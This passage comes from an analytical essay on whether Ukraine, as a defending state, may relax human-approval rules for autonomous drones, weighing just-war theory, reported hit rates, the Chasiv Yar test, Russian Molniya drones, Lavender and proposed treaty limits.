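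Downes studied deliberate attacks on civilians, which are much worse than accepting more mistakes from a drone. If governments under pressure drop the rule against such attacks, they will probably drop a rule on human approval sooner. His findings give two reasons to distrust an exception that depends on a government's own sense of danger. Desperation affects aggressors as well as defenders once a war drags on, and a desperate government is a poor judge of whether it has run out of alternatives. His finding on conquest, however, supports the defender's case. If armies that want to annex land tend to attack its inhabitants, a state facing annexation has more reason to fear for its people than one facing a limited war.

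### What kind of emergency autonomy requires

Walzer designed his doctrine to address the deliberate killing of civilians. Dropping a requirement for human approval is usually a much smaller step, though how much smaller depends on the effect on civilians.

Some relaxations leave civilians no worse off. An interceptor that attacks drones over empty fields, or software that makes no more mistakes than a pilot with a clear video feed, does not override anyone's right to life. A defender can use them by changing its own policy, without claiming an emergency. If it had signed a treaty requiring human approval, it would also have to justify breaking its word and weakening a rule that protects people elsewhere. Doing so would be a real wrong, though much less grave than mass killing.

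Other relaxations expose civilians to more unintended harm, as the autonomous drones did in the invented example above. The ordinary rule of proportionality applies to attacks made under these looser limits. Walzer adds that soldiers who foresee civilian deaths must try to reduce them, even at some risk to themselves, and that it is not enough not to intend the deaths. A commander would therefore have to try shrinking the search area or limiting targets to armoured vehicles before accepting the extra harm.

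A government might propose an exception to the requirement for human approval that starts when its front is collapsing, well before anyone faces extermination. This has some merit, because the requirement is a precaution that protects civilians' rights, and breaking a precaution differs from violating the right itself. An ambulance driver may run a red light, but she must still look out for people and avoid hitting them. A drone without a radio link relies entirely on its software to avoid hitting civilians, so the lower threshold is defensible only if its attacks comply with the rules on distinction and proportionality. A collapsing front is also easier to claim falsely than a threat of extermination, which was Walzer's complaint about the sliding scale.

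Only a full supreme emergency could justify using a drone that cannot tell soldiers from civilians in an inhabited town. In Walzer's discussion of the bombers, once commanders knew that most crews would miss by miles, they could no longer honestly say that they were aiming at a factory and hitting homes by accident. Nor can a commander say this if he sends free-hunting drones into a town knowing that their software will often pick the wrong people. Whatever target he writes in the order, the deaths are a predictable result of the method.

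Britain already had its bombers in 1940, but a defender must develop, train and test autonomous weapons before it can use them. If it waits for the emergency to begin, the weapons may not be ready in time, but if it prepares in advance, it will still have them when the emergency ends. Walzer writes that refugee scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they learned that the Germans had made little progress. The project continued anyway, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan.

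### Ukraine in 2022 and in 2026

Ukraine's danger was clearly imminent in the first weeks of the invasion. Russian troops landed at an airfield outside Kyiv on the first day, and American officials warned that the capital could fall within days. The gravity of the danger was harder to judge. Russia evidently meant to replace the government and end the country's independence, which is not grave enough by Primoratz's standard. But Vladimir Putin had claimed in a 2021 essay that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which gave Ukrainians reason to fear for more than their government. When the Russians withdrew from the Kyiv region around the end of March, they left the bodies of hundreds of civilians in the town of Bucha. A Ukrainian leader deciding in February could reasonably have feared a campaign against the people, but could not have known its extent.

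The claim fails more clearly because Ukraine had other ways to defend itself. Its forces stopped the advance on Kyiv with artillery, anti-tank missiles and drones under human control. Ukraine had no stock of drones that hunt for targets on their own, and it did not need to endanger civilians with such drones to save the capital.

By late 2026 the evidence that the threat to Ukraine was grave had grown stronger. Russia declared in September 2022 that it had annexed four more Ukrainian regions, which fits Downes's account of conquest. In March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest over the unlawful deportation of Ukrainian children. The threat to people in the occupied areas goes beyond a change of government.

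The threat to Ukraine's survival has become less imminent. Nearly five years after the invasion, the country is fighting a war of attrition with a working government and its own drone industry. During 2026 its cabinet opened combat data to software developers and its army set up units to test AI, which suggests that it does not expect to fall within days. The danger therefore meets Walzer's condition of seriousness but not imminence.

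A Ukrainian official could object that attrition can defeat a country slowly, and that by the time collapse is visible it may be too late to act. Orend's definition of imminence partly meets this objection. He would call a danger imminent if a state will lose and then suffer massacre unless it takes exceptional measures, however many weeks the defeat takes. Under this definition, Ukraine would have to show that its lines will break unless it relaxes the limits, that they would hold if it did, and that more shells, soldiers or foreign help could not hold them instead. A shortage of pilots along part of the front shows that autonomous drones would be useful there, but it is far from enough to establish these conditions.

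## What does a defender gain and lose by removing human approval?

To plead necessity, Ukraine would have to show that removing human approval brings a military gain that milder steps, such as letting a weapon home in on a target chosen by a pilot, cannot provide.

Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says drones carry out 95 percent of battlefield strikes. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* gives about the same share for Russian losses along the front. But people flew most of those drones or chose their targets, so neither figure measures the value of autonomy. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from a Washington think tank, found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select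 and attack targets independently.

### Jamming, pilots and speed

Jamming does the most damage near the end of a flight, when hills and trees begin to block the pilot's signal to the descending drone and the jammers protecting the target are closest. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian team for six months in 2024 and 2025, found ordinary drones "highly susceptible" to jamming. Axe (2026) quotes him in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* to describe a problem that software has since largely solved.

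Factories can also build drones faster than the army can train pilots. A *New York Times* article by Maria Varenikova, reposted in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026), reports that the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall can make 50,000 interceptor drones a month. Its pilots are on duty around the clock, and each can fly only one mission at a time. Pilots have also become prime targets.

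Speed matters most in air defence. Russia sends waves of Shahed attack drones at Ukrainian cities every day, and some newer models have jet engines. A drone flying at 400 kilometres an hour covers nearly seven kilometres in a minute, so a short delay between detection and launch can put it out of reach. A pilot attacking a truck on a supply road usually has more time.

### Hit rates and who counted them

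Most people who publish hit rates have a reason to want them high. Manufacturers are selling a product, and officials are defending a policy. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) describes a scheme in which army units earn points for verified kills and exchange them for drones and other equipment.

The best-known estimate for AI guidance comes from Kateryna Bondar, who interviewed Ukrainian officials and developers for her CSIS study. Breaking Defense (2025) reported her findings. For drones that receive the pilot's signal through a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, the closest figure is a manufacturer's claim in The Moscow Times (2025). *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) covers air defence against the faster Russian drones.

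| Method | Reported result | Source and interest |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with a radio link | 43% of flights hit; 20–30% if missions the team had to decline count as failures | Jajcay, writing about his own team; nothing to sell |
| Fibre-optic and other Ukrainian drones | 80% hit, against 25% for Russian drones | Head of the drone maker Technohawk, in The Moscow Times |
| Homing on a target the pilot chose | 70–80% hit, against 10–20% without AI | Bondar's interviews, some with developers |
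| The same, as a ratio | Three or four times as likely to hit | Breaking Defense, drawing on Bondar |
| AI-assisted interceptors | Up to 95% success | UNITED24 Media, which the government backs |
| All defences against jet drones | 55% shot down | Zoria, for a Ukrainian outlet |
| Free hunting in a set area | Two soldiers and a truck, from ten drones | One developer's account |

Homing helps, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline hit rate. Going from 20 to 70 percent multiplies hits by 3.5, while starting from Jajcay's 43 percent multiplies them by only 1.6. His team may have flown better than average or chosen easier targets. The gain is also smaller for a whole army than for one drone. Kyiv wanted about half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. If those hit three or four times as often as the rest, the whole fleet would hit 2 to 2.5 times as often as before.

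The interceptor figure is the weakest in the table because it is a maximum from a photo caption, with no number of launches. It is unrelated to the other "95 percent" that Fedorov quoted, which was the share of the interception process that a company called MaXon had automated. Varenikova's article gives a better sense of scale, reporting that SkyFall's interceptors made dozens of AI-assisted strikes between November 2025 and June 2026, among thousands of interceptions overall. AI was then a small part of a defence that relied mainly on human pilots.

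### How much of the gain needs full autonomy?

Most of the measured improvement comes from homing, in which a person still chooses the target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which the Lupynis, a drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, homed on a moving car. This model can home over distances of up to 500 metres, and dozens of military units use it. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot with the call sign Mex recalls hitting what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, and says he could not have reached it without such guidance.

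Homing does not help if the link fails before the pilot sees a target. A fibre-optic cable may help in that case, and Ukraine has moved towards using cables quickly. The National Guard now uses them on 70 percent of its drones, up from about 20 percent, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The spool makes a drone heavier and slower, and Ukrainian soldiers quoted in CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* complain of limited range and long preparation.

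Ukraine has too few fibre-optic drones. Its army received 352,000 between July 2025 and January 2026, yet an officer in the Khartiia brigade told Ukrainska Pravda that direct state supply met at most a third of his unit's demand. The drones' cables cannot reach every target, but the shortage is partly due to a lack of money and factories. A government that pleads necessity for removing human approval would have to explain why it could not buy more cable first.

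Steps short of removing human approval also ease the shortage of pilots. By April 2026 Ukrainian operators were shooting down drones from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says* (2026), so a pilot in a safe city can cover whichever region is under attack. MaXon's system automates everything after an operator chooses the target and authorises the attack.

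Once software handles the rest of an interception, removing human approval would save little more of a pilot's time. In an invented example, a pilot spends ten minutes on each interception, including ten seconds to recognise the target and approve the attack. Software that does everything except recognition and approval frees 590 of the 600 seconds, and removing the pilot from those steps frees the other ten. Even if they took a full minute, automation that left them to the pilot would free nine-tenths of the pilot's time.

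If each approval takes ten seconds, one person would need almost 17 minutes to approve attacks on 100 drones, which is too long if they all cross the region in five. Air defence against massed drones is therefore the best military case for removing approval. The drones carry no people, but falling debris could still injure someone and interceptors could attack a misidentified aircraft. Several people could share the approvals, or a supervisor could let the interceptors attack unless she stopped them.

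Removing human approval is harder to justify for attacks on people and vehicles on the ground. Full autonomy helps there mainly when a drone flies beyond a reliable communications link to search for targets whose position nobody knows in advance, such as a convoy. Since spring 2026 Ukraine has used AI-guided "middle-strike" drones against Russian supply lines up to about 150 miles behind the front. Axe credits homing for their success, but George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) that one of them, the Hornet, has partial AI guidance that lets it select its own target inside Russian-held territory.

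If Barros is right, some Ukrainian drones already do what the defence ministry's rule reportedly forbids. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), soldiers from Khartiia also describe drones that can work with or without a pilot. But neither account separates the hits a person chose from those software chose, so the gain from free hunting alone is unknown.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

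The best-known Ukrainian use of free hunting is a test that became public in June 2026 through New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The magazine's source, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that around mid-2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar with their "Terminator mode" switched on.

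The drones cut their communications link, searched with onboard software and attacked without any human decision about individual targets. Their instructions covered everything in the area, and Kokhanovskyy said, "Everything it sees will be killed." The crew had no video, and pilots later flew other drones over the area to inspect the result. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes his summary: "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

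If each of those hits took one drone, three of the ten hit a target, which is within the range Jajcay reported for ordinary piloted drones. The other seven either hit nothing or hit something that the later flights did not detect. Those flights could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but not whether a soldier had been trying to surrender or was already wounded. Small Wars Journal notes that such weapons may leave no operator logs or video, which makes an attack hard to investigate and easy to deny.

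Everything known about the test comes from Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. He develops drones and may gain from a reputation for advanced ones. But he was describing conduct that his own government officially rules out, at an event run by its embassy, so he is less likely to have made it up entirely. Some headlines called the killings he described the first by autonomous weapons, though a UN panel had reported in 2021 that drones in Libya could attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that those drones had killed anyone in that way.

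Tom's Hardware describes the mission as a one-off. The army may not have repeated it because of the ministry's ban, and officials at the press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Another possible reason is a poor result. One academic who commented on the test concluded that it must have shown that keeping people involved works better militarily. The pause has since ended. Fedorov says Ukraine is now testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that no deaths from those attacks have come to light.

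### Errors, decoys and friendly troops

A drone pilot called Bohdan, whose unit tried AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly on rough ground. The technology has improved since 2025, and the strikes on convoys suggest that it now follows moving vehicles better. But that does not mean it can tell which side a vehicle belongs to.

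In SkyFall's exercises in a Ukrainian forest, staff walked around a clearing pretending to be Russians. The software found one of them, locked on and waited for the pilot's order. It had detected a person, but only the pilot could have known that he was a colleague. Varenikova reports that telling friendly troops from enemy ones remains a major challenge. This is a daily problem on much of the front, because small groups from both sides move through the wide, disputed zone between the armies. Before sending free-hunting drones there, a commander would have to pull his own soldiers out or know exactly where they were.

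Decoys exploit the same weakness. In SkyFall's demonstration, the interceptor went after a lightweight replica of a Shahed, as its makers intended. Russia has long sent cheap imitation drones alongside armed ones to use up Ukrainian defences, and both armies put dummy vehicles in fields. A pilot can fall for a dummy vehicle too, but may notice that it has no tracks behind it or has not moved for a week. When a decoy fools an interceptor, the defender loses the interceptor, but a ground-attack drone that rejects a dummy tank and keeps searching may attack a tractor by mistake.

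Some experts answer that autonomous weapons should be compared with artillery. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports their view that armies should one day have to put AI in weapons, because shells and unguided bombs cannot detect what they are about to hit. This is a good argument for adding software that can call off an attack, but a weaker one for letting software start an attack, since a shell lands near the place an officer picked, while a searching drone may travel kilometres from that place.

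### What Russia has fielded

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that AI-equipped Russian and Ukrainian drones still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians, 19-year-old student Tetiana Bubynets and two men, near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian investigators concluded that nobody was steering the drone.

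The drone was a Molniya, a cheap craft that looks like a model aeroplane. Its operators had programmed it to fly to that petrol station and choose its exact target there, probably the propane tanks. Investigators based their conclusion on several findings:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for talking to an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
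- Wreckage contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars.
- The computer's memory was not encrypted. It held terrain images for navigation and code that showed which objects the drone had learned to attack.

This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the Ukrainian test, though it comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But Meduza points out that the *Times* did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Bondar called the computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Ukraine says the tests in Zaporizhzhia began in May and that their targets include military recruitment centres as well as petrol stations.

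These drones are a narrow form of free hunting, because a person picks the site and software picks the object. Russian operators deliberately sent the drone to a petrol station, a civilian site, so better recognition software would only have made the attack more accurate. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached the fuel tanks. Such drones are also protected by having no antenna, since jammers have no link to break and defenders cannot detect them by their radio signals.

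Most Russian drones are less autonomous. The maker of one fibre-optic model, the Knyaz Vandal, claims that Russia produces up to 50,000 a month. A Russian defence industry source told the state news agency TASS that AI now lets one operator switch between several drones in flight and shortens training by one to two months. The Institute for the Study of War relayed this claim without confirming it. Russia also plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027, according to Russian documents that President Volodymyr Zelensky says Ukraine has obtained. Ukraine therefore faces some weapons that attack without human approval and many more that require it, and only the jet drones put much pressure on Ukraine to speed up its own approvals.

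### Approval without checking

Human approval protects civilians only if the person really checks the machine's suggestions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept them without checking, and operators will learn it if they gain nothing by disagreeing. Andrew Hoskins told UNITED24 Media that an operator who agrees with the software and is right pleases everyone, while one who disagrees and is right changes nothing.

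The most detailed account of such approval comes from Gaza. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 a second war of independence, though whether it was defensive is a separate question. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and its partner site Local Call published interviews by Yuval Abraham with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

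Officers approved each name on Lavender's list and aircrews carried out the attacks, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. But one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and called himself a stamp of approval. The officers said the army relied on the list after a check of several hundred names found it about 90 percent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Officers also said they could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a single junior fighter.

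The Israeli army denied most of this. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, said analysts had to examine each target independently, and denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Later reporting supported part of the officers' account. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. It also reported that the army used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, then turned to an AI-based method to find new ones on a large scale. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said it had followed the law. The figures of 20 seconds and 10 percent still rest on what unnamed officers told reporters.

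Israel's case could support either side of the argument about Ukraine. If approval takes 20 seconds and nobody looks hard, civilians lose little protection when it is removed. But the officers blamed the pace and the numbers that their superiors demanded, and those superiors would also have set an autonomous weapon's instructions. A defender that feels close to destruction has the same reasons to hurry. Ukraine's approval rule therefore protects civilians only as far as its pilots have the time and information to judge a target. A pilot watching one truck on a video feed is much better placed to do that than an officer working through a list of names.

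### What Ukrainians say

Fedorov is the strongest advocate of more autonomy. He wants robots and drones to fight wherever possible because "that is how we save the lives of our soldiers". Many soldiers agree. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) describes two who asked for a photograph with him in a Kyiv café. Fedorov has also compared autonomous weapons to nuclear weapons, saying that countries that own them "will be protected". His strategy caused conflict inside the military command, according to RazomUA, and he lost his post in July 2026.

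Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, plays down the danger, calling his drones "just sort of calculators" and saying that people decide how to use any tool. His company relies on a person to select the target, so his reassurance does not cover weapons without that safeguard. SkyFall's managers and Ukrainian commanders also insist on human confirmation before a kill, which Varenikova describes as an ethical limit rather than a technical one. SkyFall is quietly testing software that picks out people.

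Others are more worried. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the air defences of Zaporizhzhia and has seen what the Russian drones do, called them "a risk for the whole world". Zelensky has told the United Nations that drones will soon attack people by themselves and that small terrorist groups will get them too, though his own government is developing such weapons.

Valeriya Ionan, an aide to Fedorov, says he expects the "kill zone", the drone-dominated strip along the front, to empty of people until robots fight each other there. Free hunting in such a place would endanger almost nobody. But infantry from both armies still hold positions there, and some of the people a drone would find are wounded.

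## Does it matter on whose soil the weapons are used?

When a Ukrainian drone mistakes a civilian for a soldier, the victim is usually Ukrainian, because most of the war takes place on Ukrainian land. Most of Russia's mistakes also kill Ukrainians, who never chose this war. A defender can therefore argue that, unlike its attacker, it mainly puts its own people at risk, and that they may choose to accept that risk.

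### McMahan on cluster munitions

McMahan makes a version of this argument about cluster munitions, which are shells and bombs that scatter many small explosives. Some of these fail to go off and can kill civilians, particularly children, years later. More than 100 states have banned cluster munitions, but Russia, Ukraine and the United States have not, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. When McMahan wrote, the ground war was entirely on Ukrainian territory. Since Ukrainians would have to live among the unexploded munitions, he thinks it can be argued that they should decide whether the military benefit is worth the danger. They could reduce that danger by clearing the land afterwards. He accepts this argument only "with certain grave reservations", which he does not list.

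McMahan's argument extends his reply to Noam Chomsky, who suggested in 2022 that Ukraine should accept a settlement rather than be destroyed. McMahan answers that Ukrainians have the right to choose between the risks of more war and the certainty of subjugation.

Applied to autonomous weapons, the argument runs as follows:

1. Drones that hunt for targets without human approval would help Ukraine to expel the invader.
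2. Some of them will hit civilians by mistake.
3. Most of those civilians will be Ukrainian, because the fighting is in Ukraine.
4. People who would bear a risk and share in its benefits should decide whether to take it.
5. So Ukraine may decide to use the drones, and outsiders should not forbid it.

The evidence for step 1 is still thin, but the bigger difficulty is in the last two steps, which replace the people at risk with the state. A government may have the authority to expose its citizens to danger without their having consented to it. Similarly, a patient's neighbours cannot vote to have him undergo a risky operation, though he can agree to it himself. McMahan's argument is about authority, so it is a good reply to a foreign official who wants to overrule Ukrainians about their own safety, but not to a mother whose son died because software mistook his umbrella for a rifle.

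Autonomous drones also differ from cluster munitions in leaving much less danger behind, which counts in their favour. Unexploded munitions endanger whoever lives on the land later, though a future government can clear them. A drone's mistake kills people near the fighting at once, so the risk falls on a small group instead of the whole country.

The other difference is that the weapons spread to other countries. Ukrainians can accept risks to themselves, but not on behalf of people elsewhere who may one day face the same software.

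### Who has agreed to the risk?

States routinely impose risks without unanimous consent, as when they conscript soldiers or fire artillery near their own towns. So the fact that some Ukrainians would refuse is not a sufficient objection. But the argument that Ukraine may accept the risk on its own soil becomes much weaker if the people in most danger have the least say.

Free-hunting drones are most useful beyond the reach of a radio link, which for Ukraine mostly means over roads and villages behind Russian lines. Nobody can hold an honest vote among the people living there under occupation, and a resident who publicly supported Ukrainian strikes would risk arrest. The government can reply that these people also have the most to gain from liberation, so they would probably agree if anyone could ask them. Some surely would, but others might prefer to wait, or might accept strikes on barracks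 but not on the road they use to reach a hospital. Kyiv could ask people who have fled the occupied towns, whose relatives are often still there, but those who fled may be more willing to take risks than those who stayed.

Opinion in unoccupied Ukraine may also be a poor guide. McMahan cites the columnist Thomas Friedman, who visited Kyiv in 2023 and found almost everyone he spoke to determined to recover every inch of territory. McMahan concedes that people in the areas where most of the fighting takes place may see it differently. Suppose a country has a million people and the drones would search an area where 10,000 of them live. If 80 percent of the others support the drones but only 20 percent of those 10,000 do, national support is still 79.4 percent, even though most of the people who would bear the risk reject it.

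Young children cannot consent, and dissenters have refused to. A child's parents or government may still have to decide for the child, as they do about evacuation, but whoever decides must give full weight to the child's safety. Staying in a front-line village is not consent either, since many who remain are old or ill, or have nowhere to go.

The law does not let an invaded state relax the rules on attacks when it fights on its own soil, even in occupied areas, where an exemption would matter most. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I applies these rules to all territory, including a state's own territory under enemy control. A Ukrainian commander who sends drones over occupied Donetsk must therefore take the same precautions as he would over a foreign city.

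Even if every Ukrainian agreed to the use of these weapons, their consent would cover only Ukrainians. A Russian soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender has his own claim not to be killed.

The argument would also help the aggressor, because it depends on whose civilians live where the weapons are used, not on who is in the right. Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held part of it for months. The Russian drones that hunted them endangered Russian villagers, so Moscow could have claimed the same right to accept the risk on its people's behalf. It could make the same claim in Donetsk, since it says Donetsk is now Russian.

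An army has more reason to be careful around its own people, whose relatives vote and serve in its ranks, than around foreigners. This makes it somewhat more credible that Ukraine would keep the weapons' error rate down on its own soil, although soldiers may be less careful around residents they suspect of collaborating.

### Strikes inside Russia

That motive is much weaker across the border. In July 2023, after drones had hit office buildings in Moscow, President Zelensky said the war was returning to Russia's "symbolic centres and military bases" and called this fair. Enemark (2024), in *Returning the War to Russia*, accepts attacks on bases because they weaken the invading army directly and may force Russia to move air defences away from the front, but considers attacks on symbolic centres wrong if the centres are not military, because the people in them pose no military threat.

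At the UN Security Council in December 2023, after the strike on Belgorod, the British envoy said that anyone looking for someone to blame for Russian deaths should start with Putin. Enemark grants that Ukrainian drones would probably have killed no Russian civilians that year if Russia had not invaded, but he holds that people who resist justly are still partly responsible for the harm they do. He compares the envoy's remark to the view of William T. Sherman, the Union general who burned Atlanta in 1864, that those who start a war are to blame for all its horrors.

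Some anonymous Ukrainian officials have defended the strikes inside Russia for their psychological effect. Enemark objects to killing civilians to put pressure on their leader, and doubts that it would work. Russia locked up more than 20,000 people in 2022 alone for publicly opposing the war, so frightened city dwellers have little power to end it. British bombing in the Second World War made German civilians more determined to support their government, and he fears that drone strikes could likewise strengthen Russians' support for Putin. The strikes could also draw other countries into the war.

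McMahan, who ties liability to responsibility, reaches nearly the same conclusion, although he thinks a leading propagandist may be more responsible for the war than most soldiers. Enemark's test would protect the propagandist because it depends on whether a person is physically dangerous. Software cannot judge a passer-by's responsibility for an invasion, so on either view an autonomous drone may not hunt people in a Russian city.

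Enemark was writing about drones that people steered or programmed in advance. A drone that flies to the coordinates of an airfield attacks a target that a person chose. If it instead searches the site for a target on arrival, it works like the Russian drones that attacked petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia, and the choice of site matters even more. In August 2026 a Ukrainian attack in Tatarstan, far from the front, killed at least 13 people, according to local authorities. Goff (2026) reports in *Could deadly strikes inside Russia backfire on Ukraine?* that Ukraine says it aims to disrupt Russia's energy sector, while Moscow accuses it of targeting civilians. A refinery that supplies the army can be a lawful target, but expected harm to workers and neighbours still counts in the proportionality test.

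The own-soil argument does not support Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons inside Russia. The Russians who would suffer from its drones' mistakes did not choose the risk and would gain little from it, at least directly. Long-range drones also make responsibility harder to trace. Enemark notes that Kyiv rarely acknowledged its strikes, which was easier because Russia had no pilot to capture and question. A drone without a radio link also has no control signal to trace.

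### Defensive wars and defensive weapons

Officials sometimes justify autonomous weapons by calling them defensive, and the word can describe either the war or the weapon's task. Ukraine is fighting a defensive war, but its soldiers attack when they retake a village. Russian crews perform a defensive task when they shoot down drones above an ammunition depot in occupied Ukraine, even though Russia is the aggressor. That depot supplies the invasion, so a defensive weapon can help an aggressor keep attacking.

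Many states already have autonomous air defences. Kleczkowska lists the Israeli Iron Dome, the American Phalanx, the Dutch Goalkeeper, the German MANTIS, the Russian Kashtan and two Chinese systems. She adds that whether autonomy is defensive or offensive depends on the task and how people use it. The same armed quadcopter can guard a Ukrainian trench and later help to storm a Russian one.

The best-known call for a ban blurred this distinction. In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which more than 34,000 people have signed, AI and robotics researchers asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The letter does not define "offensive". The signatories' reasons do not fit reading it as "used by an aggressor", which would leave Ukraine free to use any autonomous weapon. They feared that these weapons would be so cheap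 and easy to make that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and warlords, which could happen whoever built them first. Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet set criteria and kills them, which is close to the drones that Ukraine reportedly tested near Chasiv Yar in a defensive war.

A treaty that banned "offensive" autonomous weapons would give every army a reason to call its weapons defensive. A rule that specified what the weapons may attack and where would be easier to apply.

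### Rules by function and place

Most current proposals set limits that do not depend on who started the war. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) repeated its call to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, and the December 2025 draft from the UN expert group, CCW GGE on LAWS (2025), included a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. These remain proposals. Russia's delegate said at a preparatory meeting in September that the country saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

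Rules of this kind can still help a defender more than its attacker, even though they treat both alike. A rule that permits autonomous air defence gives more help to whichever side faces more missiles and drones. Suppose an aggressor launches 500 drones a night at the defender's cities and the defender launches 100 back. If autonomy lets each side shoot down an extra 20 percent of incoming drones, the defender stops 100 more a night and the aggressor stops 20 more. The rule has this effect without anyone having to decide which side is the aggressor. Ukraine's advantage would shrink as it sent more drones into Russia, and would reverse if it sent more than it received.

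The interceptors would need their own limits. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet after its software classified the jet as an incoming missile, killing both crew members. A rule could confine autonomous interceptors to uncrewed targets, or to airspace without civilian flights. Ukraine closed its skies to airliners on the first day of the invasion, so it could probably have met the second condition without losing much.

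Another possible rule would permit autonomous attacks on military vehicles inside a fixed zone that civilians have left. This rule suits a state defending its own border, because it knows the ground, can evacuate its citizens and can wait for the enemy to come. Simpson and Müller's system for patrolling eastern Ukraine, which would attack only Russian armour and artillery, would fit the rule well.

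But an aggressor that has seized land also has to defend it. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and by January 1991 its troops were behind fortifications, waiting for the coalition to attack. In the summer of 2023 Ukrainian brigades lost many vehicles trying to break through Russian defences in the south, and Russian autonomous weapons in a cleared zone would have made a breakthrough even harder. A rule based on where the weapons are used therefore favours whichever side is defending ground, which is normally the victim at the start of an invasion and often the invader later.

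An occupier might also empty a zone by driving out its inhabitants. The Fourth Geneva Convention allows an occupier to evacuate an area temporarily for the residents' safety or for imperative military reasons, but not to deport them. A treaty would have to stop an army from gaining permission to use autonomous weapons by breaking that rule.

A ban on targeting people would hurt Ukraine the most. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called autonomous attacks on people a "moral red line" in a joint appeal that Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August. Such a ban protects the wounded and those trying to surrender, whom software is likely to fail to recognize. But Russian infantry often advance on foot in small groups, and Ukraine, with fewer soldiers, has a strong reason to want drones that can find them. Under the ban, a pilot would still have to choose each target. Both armies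 would give up the same weapon, but the loss would hurt the side with fewer pilots more.

Ukraine's drones could hunt armoured vehicles on a supply road under most of these rules, if civilians rarely used the road and the search was short. Trucks are a harder case, because an army truck and a grain truck can look alike from above. The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by their nature, such as tanks, which would rule out attacking an ordinary truck even when it carried shells.

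Drafting these rules is difficult because armies increasingly connect their weapons through shared networks. The UN experts' 2026 definition covers any combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of" attacking on its own. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the sensor that finds a target, the computer that checks it and the weapon that fires may change from one attack to the next. A camera that helps interceptors shoot down Shaheds could also guide drones towards soldiers on a road. A treaty that allowed the first use and banned the second would have to regulate each attack, since the equipment would be the same.

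## Who decides which side is defending?

A rule about targets and places applies to both armies, whichever one invaded, but an exemption for the defender requires someone to decide which side is defending. If each government decides for itself, both will probably claim the exemption, because governments that attack their neighbours usually say they are defending themselves.

### Russia's claim of self-defence

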